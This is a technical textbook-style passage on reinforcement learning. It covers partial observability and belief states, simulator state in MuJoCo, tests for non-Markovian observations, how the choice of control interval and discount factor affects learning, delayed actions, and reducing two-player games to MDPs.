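A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) describes this situation formally. It extends an MDP with a set of observations and a probability O(o | s′, a) of seeing o when action a has led to state s′. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) brought methods for such problems from operations research into artificial intelligence. An optimal policy for a POMDP may depend on everything the agent has seen and done so far. The number of possible histories multiplies with every step, so a policy can't simply list an action for each one.

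A belief state compresses the history without losing anything useful. It is a probability distribution b over the hidden states, and the agent updates it after each action a and observation o:

b′(s′) = O(o | s′, a) Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) b(s) / Pr(o | b, a)

The sum gives the probability that the process has moved to each state, the factor in front weights that probability by how likely the observation is in that state, and the divisor makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

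Suppose the owner of the machine that wears out can't see its condition, only whether each item it makes is sound or faulty. A good machine makes a faulty item with probability 0.1, and a worn machine does so with probability 0.4. The machine starts good and runs for one period, after which it is worn with probability ⅓. If the next item is faulty, the probability that the machine is worn rises to (0.4 × ⅓) / (0.4 × ⅓ + 0.1 × ⅔) = ⅔. If the item is sound, the probability falls to ¼.

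The new belief depends only on the old belief, the action and the observation, so beliefs have the Markov property even when observations don't. A POMDP is therefore equivalent to an MDP whose states are beliefs. In this MDP, an action can be worth taking only for the information it provides, such as stopping the machine to inspect it. Bellman's 1957 model of a machine with hidden sources of failure already took this approach, using a summary of the operator's history as the state.

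Using beliefs as states makes the problem larger. Even two hidden states give infinitely many beliefs, one for each probability between 0 and 1, and no algorithm can solve every POMDP with an unlimited horizon. Updating the belief also requires P and O, which a learning agent usually doesn't know.

### Stacked frames and recurrent memory

Designers mostly use simpler fixes. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, notes that standard algorithms still run with the observation in place of the state, though they perform somewhat worse. Designers can recover part of the lost performance by giving the agent several recent observations at once (stacking) or a recurrent neural network, which keeps a memory as a set of numbers passed from one step to the next.

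How much of the state stacking recovers depends on the integration method and on whether the last action is included. In the cart and pole example without velocities, two successive angles give the angular velocity at the previous step exactly under CartPole-v1's default explicit Euler method. The current velocity also depends on the last push, and in the state worked out by hand earlier, the two possible pushes led to velocities 0.58 rad/s apart. No number of stacked positions can identify that push, because a push changes the velocity one step before it changes the positions. Two observations and the last action give the complete state. Under the semi-implicit method, which moves the pole at its new velocity, two observations are enough without the action.

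For Atari games, Schrittwieser and colleagues gave MuZero's network the last 32 screen images and the 32 actions that led to them, because an action in an Atari game, unlike a move in a board game, doesn't always have a visible effect.

A stack contains only the images inside its window. If the robot passed its charger 100 steps ago and keeps 32 images, the charger no longer appears in the stack. A recurrent network has no fixed window and could keep the charger's location indefinitely, but only if it learned to do so in training. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes the contents of such a memory as an implicit approximation of the belief state. Its setting is adaptive stress testing, in which a learning agent looks for disturbances that make a simulated system fail. The simulator uses its real state to report whether a failure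 has occurred and how close the system came to one, while the agent sees only part of that state.

Some designers can also avoid the need for memory by changing what the agent observes. In the pole-balancing problems, adding a velocity sensor supplies the missing information. Whitehead and Ballard's agent learned where to direct its visual attention to get the information it needed.

### MuJoCo's levels of state

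Position and velocity are the whole state of a cart and pole, but not of every simulated robot. The *Simulation* chapter of the documentation for MuJoCo, a physics engine, defines several levels of state.

| Level | Contents |
| --- | --- |
| Physics state | positions, velocities, actuator activations, history buffers |
| Full physics state | the physics state, the time, and any state that plugins declare |
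| User inputs | control signals, applied forces, poses of bodies that follow a motion-capture system, switches for constraints, free-form user data |
| Warm start | the accelerations from the previous step |
| Integration state | all of the above |
| Simulation state | the integration state and everything the engine computes from it |

Some actuators, such as simulated muscles, have an internal condition called activation. The control signal changes a muscle's activation, which produces the force. Two arms with the same posture and speed but different activations will move differently, so the state must include activation. History buffers store past control or sensor values for actuators and sensors that work with a delay, so the state includes actions that haven't yet taken effect.

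User inputs count as state because MuJoCo never clears them. If a designer tests a robot's balance by applying a sideways force and doesn't reset it to zero, the force acts on every later step.

The warm start is a less obvious part of the state. MuJoCo finds the contact forces at each step by iteratively improving a guess, starting from the previous step's accelerations. The problem has exactly one solution, so the starting point makes no perceptible difference if the solver converges. It can matter when a designer caps the number of iterations to save time, as users of MJX, MuJoCo's version for graphics processors, sometimes do. It also matters for repeating a run exactly, because tiny differences grow exponentially in many physical systems.

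According to MuJoCo's developers, the integration state is the entire input to the physics computation, so two copies of a simulation with the same integration state produce identical results. The integration state therefore has the Markov property, which smaller sets of state variables generally lack.

Standard benchmarks include much less than the simulator's full state in the agent's observation. Gymnasium's documentation page *MuJoCo* describes the state spaces of the library's eleven MuJoCo tasks as positions and velocities joined into one list. That leaves out activations, history buffers, time, plugin states, all user inputs and the warm start. For a robot whose motors have no activation and no delay, most of these entries are empty or constant, so the loss is small. Other omissions are deliberate. HalfCheetah, a running robot, has nine positions and nine velocities, but its observation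 has only 17 numbers because the default leaves out how far the robot has run. On level ground, that distance has no effect on what happens next.

Gymnasium's maintainers also warn that MuJoCo's behavior changes slightly between versions because the order of floating-point operations changes. The same state and action can therefore lead to slightly different next states after an update.

### Bodies at rest

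In a scene with many objects, most of them lie still most of the time, so recomputing their contact forces at every step is largely needless work. MuJoCo has an option to put such bodies to sleep. It groups bodies that touch or constrain one another into islands. Each tree in an island, meaning a body together with everything jointed to it, has a counter that advances at every step in which the tree moves more slowly than a threshold. When every counter in the island has reached its limit, MuJoCo sets the island's velocities to zero and stops computing its motion. The island wakes when an awake body touches it, or when the user moves it or applies a force to it.

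With sleeping enabled, positions and velocities no longer have the Markov property. Two blocks can have the same position and the same tiny velocity while one is about to fall asleep and the other has only just slowed down, so what happens next depends on how long each has been slow. Sleeping and awake blocks can also respond differently to the same event. If the user reverses gravity, an awake block rises, while a sleeping one stays on the floor until something else wakes it. A designer can also start an island asleep in mid-air, where it hangs until something disturbs it.

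MuJoCo stores all the counters and sleep markers in one short list, but adding this list to the state does not make the state complete. The developers call this apparently easy repair "a mirage". When an island falls asleep, the contacts and other quantities that MuJoCo computed for it stay frozen in memory until it wakes. These can normally be recomputed from the positions and velocities, but for a sleeping island they are part of the state. The only way to save such a simulation completely is to copy its whole data structure. The ordinary save and load functions still work, but loading wakes every sleeping island, so the restored run can differ from the saved one.

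By default, bodies with actuators never sleep, so this affects a robot less than the loose objects around it. In a manipulation task, however, the reward often depends on those objects.

### Is every simulator Markov?

There is a general argument that every simulator is still an MDP, and a deterministic one. A simulator is a computer program, so its next step depends only on the current contents of its memory and the agent's action. Even its random numbers come from a generator whose internal state is in memory. If the entire memory is taken as the state, the past adds nothing to the prediction of the next state. The program computes the reward and the terminal test from the same memory.

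The behavior of some programs also depends on things outside their memory, such as the clock or the order in which threads finish. These influences can be treated as chance, and the process is still an MDP if their probabilities don't depend on the past. If they do, the state must also include whatever causes the dependence. This is hardly a concern for MuJoCo, whose developers describe its simulations as deterministic.

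The argument is sound, but its conclusion is weak because a similar argument works for any process. If the state is the complete history, the past can't add anything to it. In chess, this state would be the full record of the game. The result is an MDP, but a useless one, because no state occurs twice within a game, and two games that reach the same position by different routes never share a state afterward. A program would have to learn the value of each state separately.

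The argument is open to three practical objections. The agent never receives the memory contents, so it still faces a POMDP, and the guarantee that a policy needs only the present state doesn't cover the agent's policy. The number of possible states can also be enormous. Four 64-bit numbers for the cart and pole already allow 2²⁵⁶ combinations, about 10⁷⁷, far more than there are reachable positions in chess, and MuJoCo's simulation state contains far more than four numbers. Finally, planning methods have to return to a state to try another action, and saving and restoring can fail, as with sleeping islands. The physics engine PhysX doesn't always restore a saved state exactly either.

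A defender can reply that these are faults of modelling, not of the formalism. The definition of an MDP requires a state with the Markov property, and the designer must find one. If a saved state doesn't restore the simulation, the designer saved the wrong variables. If the agent sees too little, the designer chose the wrong observations or should have modelled the problem as a POMDP.

The reply is correct. A simulator is always an MDP, so the useful question is whether the numbers the agent receives have the Markov property, or come close enough to it for good control. They may not, and an experiment can test this.

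### Scoring violations in observations

Mysore (2026), in *Prediction-Based Markov Violation Scores for Detecting Non-Markovian Observations in Reinforcement Learning*, proposes such a test. If observations have the Markov property, earlier observations can't improve a prediction of the next one. The test works on a recorded run in two stages. In the first, a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, predicts the next observation from the current observation and action. In the second, two linear models try to predict the errors that the forest left over. One uses only the current observation and action, and the other also uses the two pairs before them. The score is the share of the error that the history removes:

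score = (error without history − error with history) / error without history

Negative results count as 0, so the score lies between 0 and 1. The forest is needed because physics is nonlinear, and a linear model alone could make a curved relationship look like an effect of the past.

To create violations of known strength, Mysore added correlated noise to every observed quantity. At each step the noise is α times the previous noise plus a fresh random number with a standard deviation of 1, so the noise stays correlated for longer when α is larger. The experiments covered six Gymnasium tasks (CartPole, Pendulum, Acrobot, HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d) and three learning algorithms, one of which could run on only four of the tasks. Each of the 16 pairs of task and algorithm was run ten times at each of six levels of α, for a total of 960 runs.

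When Mysore added the noise to recordings of agents trained without it, the score rose with α in 7 of the 16 pairs. The clearest case was HalfCheetah, where the rank correlation between α and the score was 0.78 (1 would mean that the score always rises with the noise). The score fell as α grew in 8 pairs and showed no significant trend in one. Mysore explains the falling scores by saying that the forest is flexible enough to fit the noise pattern itself, especially in tasks with few observed quantities and regular motion, which leaves nothing for the second stage to find. But the number of observed quantities can't be the whole explanation, because the score worked in CartPole, which has four, and failed for one algorithm in Walker2d, which has 17, as many as HalfCheetah.

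The score also stayed near zero for agents that acted at random under the same noise. The noise is correlated however the agent behaves, so these observations also violate the Markov property, and the test failed to detect the violation. Mysore instead takes the low score as a sign that the test doesn't raise false alarms.

Mysore then trained agents with the noise present. Between α = 0 and α = 0.9, 13 of the 16 pairs lost a significant amount of reward. The largest drop was in HalfCheetah, from 8,920 to −42 with one algorithm. In CartPole, one algorithm's agents fell from 500 steps to 53. It is unclear how much of the loss comes from the broken Markov property, because a larger α makes the noise stronger as well as more persistent, as Mysore acknowledges. At α = 0.9 the noise has a standard deviation of about 2.3. The pole's angle in CartPole never exceeds 0.21 rad during an episode, so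 noise of that size would hide it even without correlation. The perfect score of 500 steps at α = 0 suggests that those runs had no noise.

A smaller experiment is more convincing because it involves no noise. Mysore set the two velocities in CartPole's observation to zero and trained two kinds of agent, one that saw only the current observation and one that also saw the previous two.

| Observation | Score, random agent | Score, trained agent | Steps lasted, no history | Steps lasted, with history |
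| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All four numbers | 0.000 | 0.000 | 500 | 500 |
| Velocities set to zero | 0.002 | 0.421 | 43 | 500 |

Without velocities, the agent with no history lost 91% of its reward, and adding two earlier observations restored all of it. The test detects the problem only in data from a trained agent, where the score is 0.421. A designer who ran it before training, when it would save the most effort, would get 0.002 and conclude that the observation was fine.

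The agent with history lasted the full 500 steps without having the complete state. Its input was three successive positions and angles, with no actions, so under the default Euler method it couldn't see the effect of its last push. It could probably compensate for much of this, because it had chosen that push largely from observations still in its stack.

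## Actions and time: when the world does not wait for a move

A chess position stays the same while a player thinks, but a pole on a cart keeps falling while the agent decides. A move in a control problem is therefore an action applied for a length of time, such as a push of 10 N to the right for 0.02 s. An MDP has steps but no unit of time, so the designer has to choose how long each step lasts. This choice affects what the agent can do and how easily it can learn to do it.

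### Physics steps and control intervals

A simulator advances in physics steps, often of 2 to 4 ms, because longer steps make the motion inaccurate or unstable. The agent usually decides less often. The time between two of its decisions is the control interval, and the simulator holds the chosen action constant for that long. In Gymnasium's Hopper, a one-legged robot, a physics step lasts 2 ms and the agent decides once every four steps, so the control interval is 8 ms. If g is the function that advances the physics by one step, the agent's transition function applies g several times with the same action:

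RESULT(s, a) = g( … g(g(s, a), a) … , a)

Programmers call the number of physics steps per action the action repeat or frame skip. In CartPole-v1 it is 1, so the physics step and the control interval are both 0.02 s. A designer could reduce the error of its Euler integration by taking four physics steps of 5 ms per decision, and the agent would still decide 50 times a second.

A control interval can be too long for the task. If the pole stands upright at rest and the cart pushes steadily in one direction, the pole reaches the 12° limit after about a sixth of a second. With an interval of that length, the agent's first decision would end the episode.

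An agent that decides every 5 ms can do anything that an agent deciding every 20 ms can do, by choosing each action four times in a row, so its best achievable return is at least as high. *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization* (Tallec, Blier and Ollivier, 2019) shows that common learning algorithms nevertheless do worse as the interval between decisions shrinks. One cause is forgetting to adjust the discount factor for the shorter interval.

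### Discounting per step and per second

The discount factor γ applies once per decision. As a rule of thumb, an agent's horizon, the stretch of future that noticeably affects its choices, is 1/(1 − γ) steps. With γ = 0.99 that is 100 steps, or 2 s at 20 ms per step. If the designer shortens the step to 5 ms without changing γ, the horizon drops to 0.5 s. Keeping it at 2 s takes 400 steps, so γ has to rise to about 0.9975.

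| Control interval | Horizon with γ = 0.99 | γ for a horizon of 2 s |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 ms | 2 s | 0.99 |
| 5 ms | 0.5 s | 0.9975 |
| 1 ms | 0.1 s | 0.9995 |

When the time between steps changes, the exact conversion raises γ to the ratio of the new interval to the old one, so cutting the interval to a quarter changes γ from 0.99 to 0.99749. In the modified cart-pole file, one class advances 0.02 s per step and another 0.002 s, so an agent with γ = 0.99 would have an effective horizon of 2 s in the first class and 0.2 s in the second.

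Shortening the interval between actions from 20 ms to 5 ms also makes the return four times as large for the same behavior if each step gives a reward of 1. Tallec and colleagues avoid this by treating the reward as a rate per second and multiplying it by the interval. A limit counted in steps also covers less time when the interval is shorter. The 500 steps of CartPole-v1 last 10 s at 20 ms per step and would last 2.5 s at 5 ms.

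### From a list of moves to a box of numbers

In chess, ACTIONS(s) is a finite list that changes with the position. In CartPole-v1, the list has the same two entries in every state. Most robot tasks replace the list with a box, which has one real number, with lower and upper limits, for each motor or control. *DriveMLP* (Canevaro, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026), for example, trains a driving planner whose action is a pair of numbers between −1 and 1, one for steering and one for acceleration, which the simulator scales to the vehicle's limits.

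The box of allowed actions is normally the same in every state, so physics, rather than a rule about legal moves as in chess, limits what an agent can do in a given state. If a robot arm's elbow is already at its stop, a command to bend it further is legal but has almost no effect. MuJoCo also clamps control signals that exceed an actuator's limits, so requesting twice the maximum torque produces the same motion as requesting the maximum.

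A box contains infinitely many actions, so a program can't try each one the way minimax tries each legal move. Trying a grid of settings works only for boxes with few dimensions. The Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot, takes 12 numbers per decision, and allowing three settings for each gives 3¹² = 531,441 actions. Algorithms for continuous actions usually train a second neural network that outputs an action directly. The widely used deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) learns an estimate of the action value Q(s, a) and adjusts the policy's output in the direction that raises that estimate. This works only if Q changes noticeably with the action, and it hardly does when the time between decisions is short.

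### Why action values fail at short intervals

Let Δ be the control interval in seconds and let γ now be the discount factor per second, so that one step discounts by γ^Δ. Let r(s, a) be the reward per second, and let f(s, a) be the rate at which the state changes under action a. For the cart and pole, f lists the two velocities and the two accelerations. V(s) is the value of the state, and ∇V(s) is its gradient, which measures how fast V changes as each number in the state changes. If the motion involves no chance, the action value is the reward for one interval plus the discounted value of the next state s′:

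Q(s, a) = Δ·r(s, a) + γ^Δ·V(s′)

When Δ is small, each part has a simple approximation:

- The state moves by its rate of change times the interval: s′ ≈ s + Δ·f(s, a).
- The value changes accordingly: V(s′) ≈ V(s) + Δ·∇V(s)·f(s, a).
- The discount is close to 1: γ^Δ ≈ 1 + Δ·ln γ, where ln γ is negative.

Multiplying these out and collecting the terms with a single Δ gives

Q(s, a) = V(s) + Δ·[ r(s, a) + ∇V(s)·f(s, a) + (ln γ)·V(s) ] + o(Δ)

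where o(Δ) stands for leftover terms that shrink faster than Δ does. The first term, V(s), doesn't depend on the action. Everything that distinguishes one action from another sits inside the bracket, and Δ multiplies the bracket. For two actions a and b, the difference is

Q(s, a) − Q(s, b) ≈ Δ·[ r(s, a) − r(s, b) + ∇V(s)·( f(s, a) − f(s, b) ) ]

so halving the interval halves the gap. The cart and pole show why. In the state worked out by hand earlier, a push to the left and a push to the right leave the pole's angular velocity 0.58 rad/s apart after 20 ms. After 1 ms they leave it only 0.03 rad/s apart, and the agent can correct a wrong push at the next decision.

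Baird (1993), in *Advantage Updating*, described this problem in a US Air Force report, and he presented the work to a wider audience in 1994. His test problem is simple enough to solve exactly. The state is a single number s, the action is its rate of change, and the reward rate is −s² − a², so the agent should bring s to zero without moving too fast. Without discounting and with a very short interval, V(s) = −s² and the bracket becomes −s² − a² − 2sa = −(s + a)². Then

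Q(s, a) ≈ −s² − Δ(s + a)²

and the best action is a = −s. At s = 1, the best action is worth −1 and the worst action between −1 and 1 is worth −1 − 4Δ. With Δ = 0.1 the gap is 0.4. With Δ = 0.0001 it is 0.0004, while the values of the states s = 0 and s = 1 still differ by 1. A neural network whose estimates are off by 0.01 would be accurate about the states and could easily rank the actions wrongly.

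To fix this, Baird stored two functions, the value V(s) and the advantage of each action relative to the best one, A(s, a) = (Q(s, a) − V(s))/Δ. Dividing by Δ keeps the differences between actions from vanishing as the time interval Δ shrinks. In his example, A(s, a) = −(s + a)² at any very short interval. He ran 100 learners of each kind until their average policy error fell below 0.001.

| Δ | Steps needed, Q-learning | Steps needed, advantage updating |
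| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 239 | 214 |
| 0.01 | 1,003 | 216 |
| 0.001 | 9,032 | 216 |
| 0.0001 | 96,764 | 216 |

Baird gave both methods formulas of exactly the right shape and tuned the learning rate more carefully for Q-learning than for his own method, so the difference comes from how the two methods learn. But the constant 216 makes his method look better than it would on a real system, because each learner started every step in a new random state. A real system has to travel from one state to another, and 216 steps of 0.0001 s would cover only about 0.02 s of motion. Harmon, Baird and Klopf (1994), in *Advantage Updating Applied to a Differential Game*, repeated the comparison on a game in which the players act in continuous time, and Q-learning again failed to converge once the steps became short.

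Tallec and colleagues proved the expansion for a general class of smooth problems and adapted Baird's idea to deep neural networks. They compared their algorithm with DDPG on five Gym tasks, measuring training in simulated seconds and rescaling the discount factor for both. Their algorithm was robust to the interval on Pendulum, BipedalWalker and Ant, while at short intervals DDPG got worse on Ant and HalfCheetah and more erratic on Pendulum. Noise made the comparison inconclusive on the cart and pole, and on HalfCheetah their algorithm was not clearly independent of the interval. They suggest that the smoothness assumption fails on HalfCheetah because it can get stuck moving on its head or back, and the value can jump at the boundary between two such ways of moving. At a jump, one brief action can make a large difference, so the gap doesn't shrink.

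They also found that a common method of exploration, occasionally choosing a random action independently at each step, stops working as the steps get shorter. Suppose the cart's agent picks left or right at random for 0.1 s. With 20 ms steps, the five pushes typically add up to about 45% of the momentum of a steady push. With 1 ms steps, the hundred pushes add up to about 10%, and the cart hardly goes anywhere new. The remedy is random noise that persists for a fixed time, however many steps that takes.

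### Noise at short intervals

Baird's argument holds even when the system is perfectly predictable. Random disturbances add a separate problem, which Cheng, Guo and Zhang analyzed in *Deterministic Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Time and State* (2025). Over one interval, the predictable part of the change in value is proportional to Δ, but the random part is proportional to √Δ, as in a random walk. An algorithm that learns from the change per second divides both by Δ, so the predictable part stays the same size while the variance of the random part grows like 1/Δ. Shortening the interval from 1 ms to 0.01 ms multiplies that variance by 100.

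The CT-DDPG algorithm keeps separate networks for the value and the advantage and compares values several steps apart. If those steps span a fixed length of time, the variance stays bounded. One test used a one-dimensional system with random disturbances and a computable best policy. At a step of 0.001, an earlier continuous-time method that directly used the problem's known structure learned faster than CT-DDPG. At a step of 0.00001, that method deteriorated, while CT-DDPG, which compared values 100 steps apart, remained stable.

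Cheng and colleagues then tested the algorithms on Pendulum, HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d, varying the time step and adding random forces to the simulated bodies. DDPG and SAC, another standard algorithm, did reasonably well at Gymnasium's usual settings but much worse with shorter steps and stronger noise. CT-DDPG did best in most settings. The version that compared only neighboring steps, which is nearly the algorithm of Tallec and colleagues, learned more slowly under short steps and strong noise. The averages come from as few as three runs each, but the noise measured in the training signal also rose as the theory predicts.

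Nguyen (2026), in *Decoupled Continuous-Time Reinforcement Learning via Hamiltonian Flow*, derives the same expansion with an extra term for random disturbances, but reports that earlier continuous-time methods still did worse than ordinary discrete-time ones, even when the time between decisions varied. Q collapses in the limit as the time between decisions approaches zero, and a control interval of 20 or 50 ms may be far enough from that limit for standard algorithms to work.

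### Repeating actions on purpose

Many designers lengthen the interval between decisions during training because it makes learning easier. Canevaro and colleagues tested this with their driving planner on nuPlan, a benchmark based on more than 1,500 hours of recorded human driving. The simulator runs at 10 steps per second, and the planner repeated each action for several steps during training but chose a new action at every step during testing. The other cars replay their recorded paths in the non-reactive test and respond to the planner in the reactive test.

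| Decisions per second in training | Non-reactive score | Reactive score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 75.23 | 77.61 |
| 1 | 90.38 | 86.51 |
| 2 | 85.13 | 82.28 |

Canevaro and colleagues explain that when each action is repeated for longer, the car travels further between decisions, so each batch of training data covers more varied situations. At one decision per second, a 15-second scenario also has only 15 decisions, which makes it easier to tell which of them mattered. At 0.5 decisions per second, the control becomes too coarse.

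The horizon may have changed along with the interval. Their discount factor of 0.7 gives a horizon of about 3.3 s at one decision per second. If they kept it at 0.7 at every rate, the horizon was 6.7 s at the slowest rate and 1.7 s at the fastest. The change in horizon probably isn't the whole explanation, because raising the factor to 0.8 at one decision per second, which gives a horizon of 5 s, lowered the score on the reactive test by only 2 points, while the slowest rate lowered it by 9.

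A planner trained at one decision rate and tested at another solves one MDP and then acts in a different one, and the best policy for the first may not be the best for the second. The planner can still drive well because it chooses each action based on the current state, and at 10 decisions per second it can correct a poor action after 0.1 s.

### Models in which time varies

The MDP can be changed in two ways to make time explicit. One keeps separate decisions but lets each of them last a different length of time. The result is a semi-Markov decision process. Its transition function gives the joint probability P(s′, τ | s, a) that the next decision comes after a time τ and in state s′. The reward R covers everything earned in between, and the discount depends on τ:

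V∗(s) = maxₐ Σ P(s′, τ | s, a) ( R(s, a, s′, τ) + γ^τ V∗(s′) ), summed over s′ and τ

A semi-Markov decision process is only "semi" Markov because, between decisions, predicting what comes next requires knowing both the last state and how long the current action has been running. In a continuous-time MDP, the waiting time follows an exponential distribution, so the time already spent waiting makes no difference and the Markov property holds at every moment. Doya, who developed learning methods for continuous time in the 1990s, credits Bradtke and Duff with adapting value learning to semi-Markov problems.

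The exponent on γ prevents the agent from overvaluing long holds. Suppose that a robot earns 1 per 20 ms step, γ is 0.99 per step, and the robot may hold an action for one step or three. With the correct discount, always holding for one step and always holding for three are both worth 100, because the robot earns the same rewards at the same times. If the designer adds up the rewards during a hold but discounts by 0.99 per decision, always holding for three steps appears to be worth 300. The agent would then learn to decide as rarely as possible, even though doing so earns no extra reward.

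In *TARC*, Sukhija, Treven and colleagues (2025) used this structure on real robots. Their policy outputs an action and the number of steps to hold it for. Each decision earns the discounted sum of rewards during the hold, minus a small penalty for deciding. They trained the Go1 policy in simulation with a shortest interval of 20 ms and compared it with policies that decided at a fixed rate, using five training runs for each.

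- A policy at a fixed 50 decisions per second earned the same reward as the adaptive policy, within a margin of 5%, but decided more than twice as often.
- A policy at a fixed 20 per second, close to the adaptive policy's average, earned a similar reward on average but was much less reliable. Its five runs scored between 21.5 and 31.7, and the adaptive runs between 29.7 and 30.6.

On the physical robot, the adaptive policy decided 365 times per 1,000 steps and earned slightly more reward than the policy that decided 50 times a second. It decided about 17 times a second while the robot stood still, and the rate rose to 50 when someone pushed it. Holding an action has a drawback that doesn't arise in a board game, because the robot doesn't respond to new observations during the hold. If someone pushes it just after a three-step hold begins, it doesn't respond for almost 60 ms.

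The other way to make time explicit removes the steps altogether. Veeravalli, Bossens and Nitanda (2026), in *Policy Gradient for Continuous-Time Robust Markov Decision Processes*, describe the motion by a differential equation, ds/dt = f(s, a), and replace the sum of rewards by an integral. The transition function then gives a rate of change instead of a next state. The Bellman optimality equation becomes the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation, which sets the largest value of the earlier bracket to zero:

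maxₐ [ r(s, a) + ∇V∗(s)·f(s, a) + (ln γ)·V∗(s) ] = 0

In Baird's example, the largest value of −(s + a)² is 0, at a = −s. The equation still distinguishes between actions, so only Q breaks down in the limit. Veeravalli and colleagues also show that standard formulas for directly improving a policy converge to their continuous-time versions as the interval shrinks, if the agent holds each action constant during the interval.

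A policy trained with fixed time steps may not work well in continuous time. In *Continuous-Time Value Iteration for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained two cooperating agents to control a pair of coupled oscillators. A standard discrete-time method came close to the best possible result in the discrete version, but its value estimates and actions were far off in the continuous version.

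### When the agent needs time to think

So far we have assumed that the agent chooses its action instantly. This is true in a simulator, because the step function waits for the next action however long the agent takes. But a real robot keeps moving while its computer runs the policy. If running the policy takes k control intervals, the action chosen from state sₜ takes effect only at time t + k.

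The latest observed state no longer has the Markov property in the agent's decision problem, even if it contains every position and velocity. What happens next depends on the actions that the agent has already chosen but the robot hasn't yet carried out. Two carts with identical positions and velocities will move apart if one has five pushes to the left waiting and the other five to the right. Adding the waiting actions to the state repairs this:

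zₜ = (sₜ, aₜ₋ₖ, …, aₜ₋₁)

At each step, the robot carries out the oldest action in the list, aₜ₋ₖ, which together with sₜ determines the probabilities of the next state. The list then drops that action and adds the new one, aₜ. The next z therefore depends only on the current z and the new action. MuJoCo similarly uses history buffers for actuators with a built-in delay.

With |A| possible actions, a list of k waiting actions can take |A|ᵏ forms, so the state space grows by that factor. For the cart and pole with a delay of 100 ms, which is five steps, the factor is 2⁵ = 32. For the Go1 with three settings per motor and a delay of only two steps, it is about 2.8 × 10¹¹. A method that stores a value for each state can't handle a state space that large. A neural network with continuous actions needs only 24 more inputs alongside the 48 that already describe the robot, although it still has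 to learn how the waiting actions will affect the robot.

If the motion is deterministic and the agent has an accurate model, it can predict the state that the waiting actions will lead to and choose its next action for that state. It loses control only during the first k steps. Those steps can matter, because a steady push for 100 ms takes an upright pole from rest to about a third of the 12° limit. If the motion is random, predictions get worse with every step of delay. When the most likely next state has a probability of 0.95 at each step, the most likely path over five steps has a probability of only 0.77.

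*Enabling Realtime Reinforcement Learning at Scale with Staggered Asynchronous Inference* (2024) treats the problem as a semi-Markov process with delay, in which some default behavior controls the system until the agent's next action arrives. Regret is the reward the agent loses compared with one that knows the best policy and acts without delay. The paper splits regret into three parts, which come from having to learn, as in any reinforcement learning problem, from acting too rarely, so that the default takes over, and from acting on old observations because of delay.

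Faster hardware reduces both inaction and delay, but other remedies reduce only one. *Handling Delay in Real-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies a neural network whose layers work in parallel. Normally, a network finishes processing one observation before it starts on the next. In this one, each layer passes on its result and immediately starts on newer data, so a network of N layers can produce actions N times as often. For large networks, this greatly lowers the regret from inaction in the worst case, where the default behavior is always a bad choice.

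Each observation still has to pass through every layer. Suppose a network has ten layers that take 4 ms each, and the control interval is 20 ms. If the layers work on one observation at a time, an action is ready every 40 ms and the agent misses every other decision. If they work in parallel, the agent makes every decision, but each action responds to the state of the robot 40 ms earlier. That is a delay of two intervals, so the agent's input should include its last two actions.

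## Players: opponents, nature and simultaneous movement

The carts and robots described so far keep moving while the agent decides, but no opponent is trying to make the agent fail. Board games have such an opponent, and PLAYER(s) determines whether minimax takes the largest or smallest value among the next states.

A control problem with one agent does not need PLAYER, but the designer must still decide how to model everything else that acts on the system, such as other robots, gusts of wind and errors in the simulated physics. The designer can include each of these in the transition probabilities or treat it as a player, and the choice can change which policy is best.

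### Turning a game into an MDP

Suppose MIN follows a fixed policy σ, where σ(b | s) is the probability that MIN makes move b in state s. MAX then faces an MDP, which we can build in four steps.

1. The states are those in which MAX has the move, plus the terminal states.
2. The actions are the legal moves, ACTIONS(s).
3. Let m = RESULT(s, a) be the state after MAX's move. If m is terminal, the next state is m with probability 1. Otherwise MIN replies, and P(s′ | s, a) is the sum of σ(b | m) over all replies b for which RESULT(m, b) = s′.
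4. The reward is UTILITY(s′, MAX) on reaching a terminal state s′ and 0 on every other step, with γ = 1.

The transition function now includes the opponent's behavior, just as it includes gravity in the cart and pole. The probabilities in step 3 sum to 1 because σ's probabilities do. Since s and a determine m, and σ depends only on m, these probabilities depend only on s and a, so the process has the Markov property. The return of each finished game equals its utility, so a policy that maximizes the expected return also maximizes MAX's expected utility against σ.

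The opponent may play randomly or badly, but its policy σ must not change over time or depend on earlier moves that the state leaves out. For example, if MIN copies the move MAX made two turns ago, the state has to include that move.

### Nim against a random opponent

In the game with a heap of three stones, let MIN choose uniformly at random among its legal moves. MAX has two options at the start:

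| MAX takes | What MIN does | Expected utility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 stone | takes 1 of the remaining 2 with probability ½, and MAX takes the last stone; takes both with probability ½ and wins | ½ × 1 + ½ × (−1) = 0 |
| 2 stones | takes the last stone | −1 |

The starting state has value 0 in this MDP and −1 under minimax. Under minimax, MAX has no reason to prefer either move, since both lose to a perfect opponent, but in the MDP taking one stone is better.

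The gap between the minimax value and the expected utility against the random opponent widens with larger heaps. The minimax value is −1 from both six and nine stones, but the expected utility is 0.5 from six and 0.75 from nine, because MIN has to choose correctly at every turn to keep its winning position.

"Optimal" therefore has a different meaning in each formalism. In an MDP, an optimal policy does at least as well as any other policy from every state, given the transition probabilities. In a game, a policy's performance depends on the opponent, and often no policy is best against every opponent. Under the minimax criterion, policies are compared by their results against the opponent that is worst for each.

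A policy that is optimal in the MDP defined by one opponent's fixed strategy can do very badly against a different opponent. Suppose an opponent in rock-paper-scissors plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. The best reply is to play paper every round, which earns ½ − ¼ = ¼ per round on average. An opponent who notices this can win every round by playing scissors.

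### When the opponent learns

The reduction fails if the opponent also learns, because σ then changes. In the Nim example, let q be the probability that MIN takes both stones from a heap of two. MAX's expected utility from taking one stone is 1 − 2q. If MIN starts at random and learns to take both, MAX's expected utility falls from 0 to −1, although the rules stay the same. A learner that averages 1,000 early games at q = ½ with 1,000 later games at q = 1 will estimate the value as about −0.5, which is higher than the correct value of −1 for future games.

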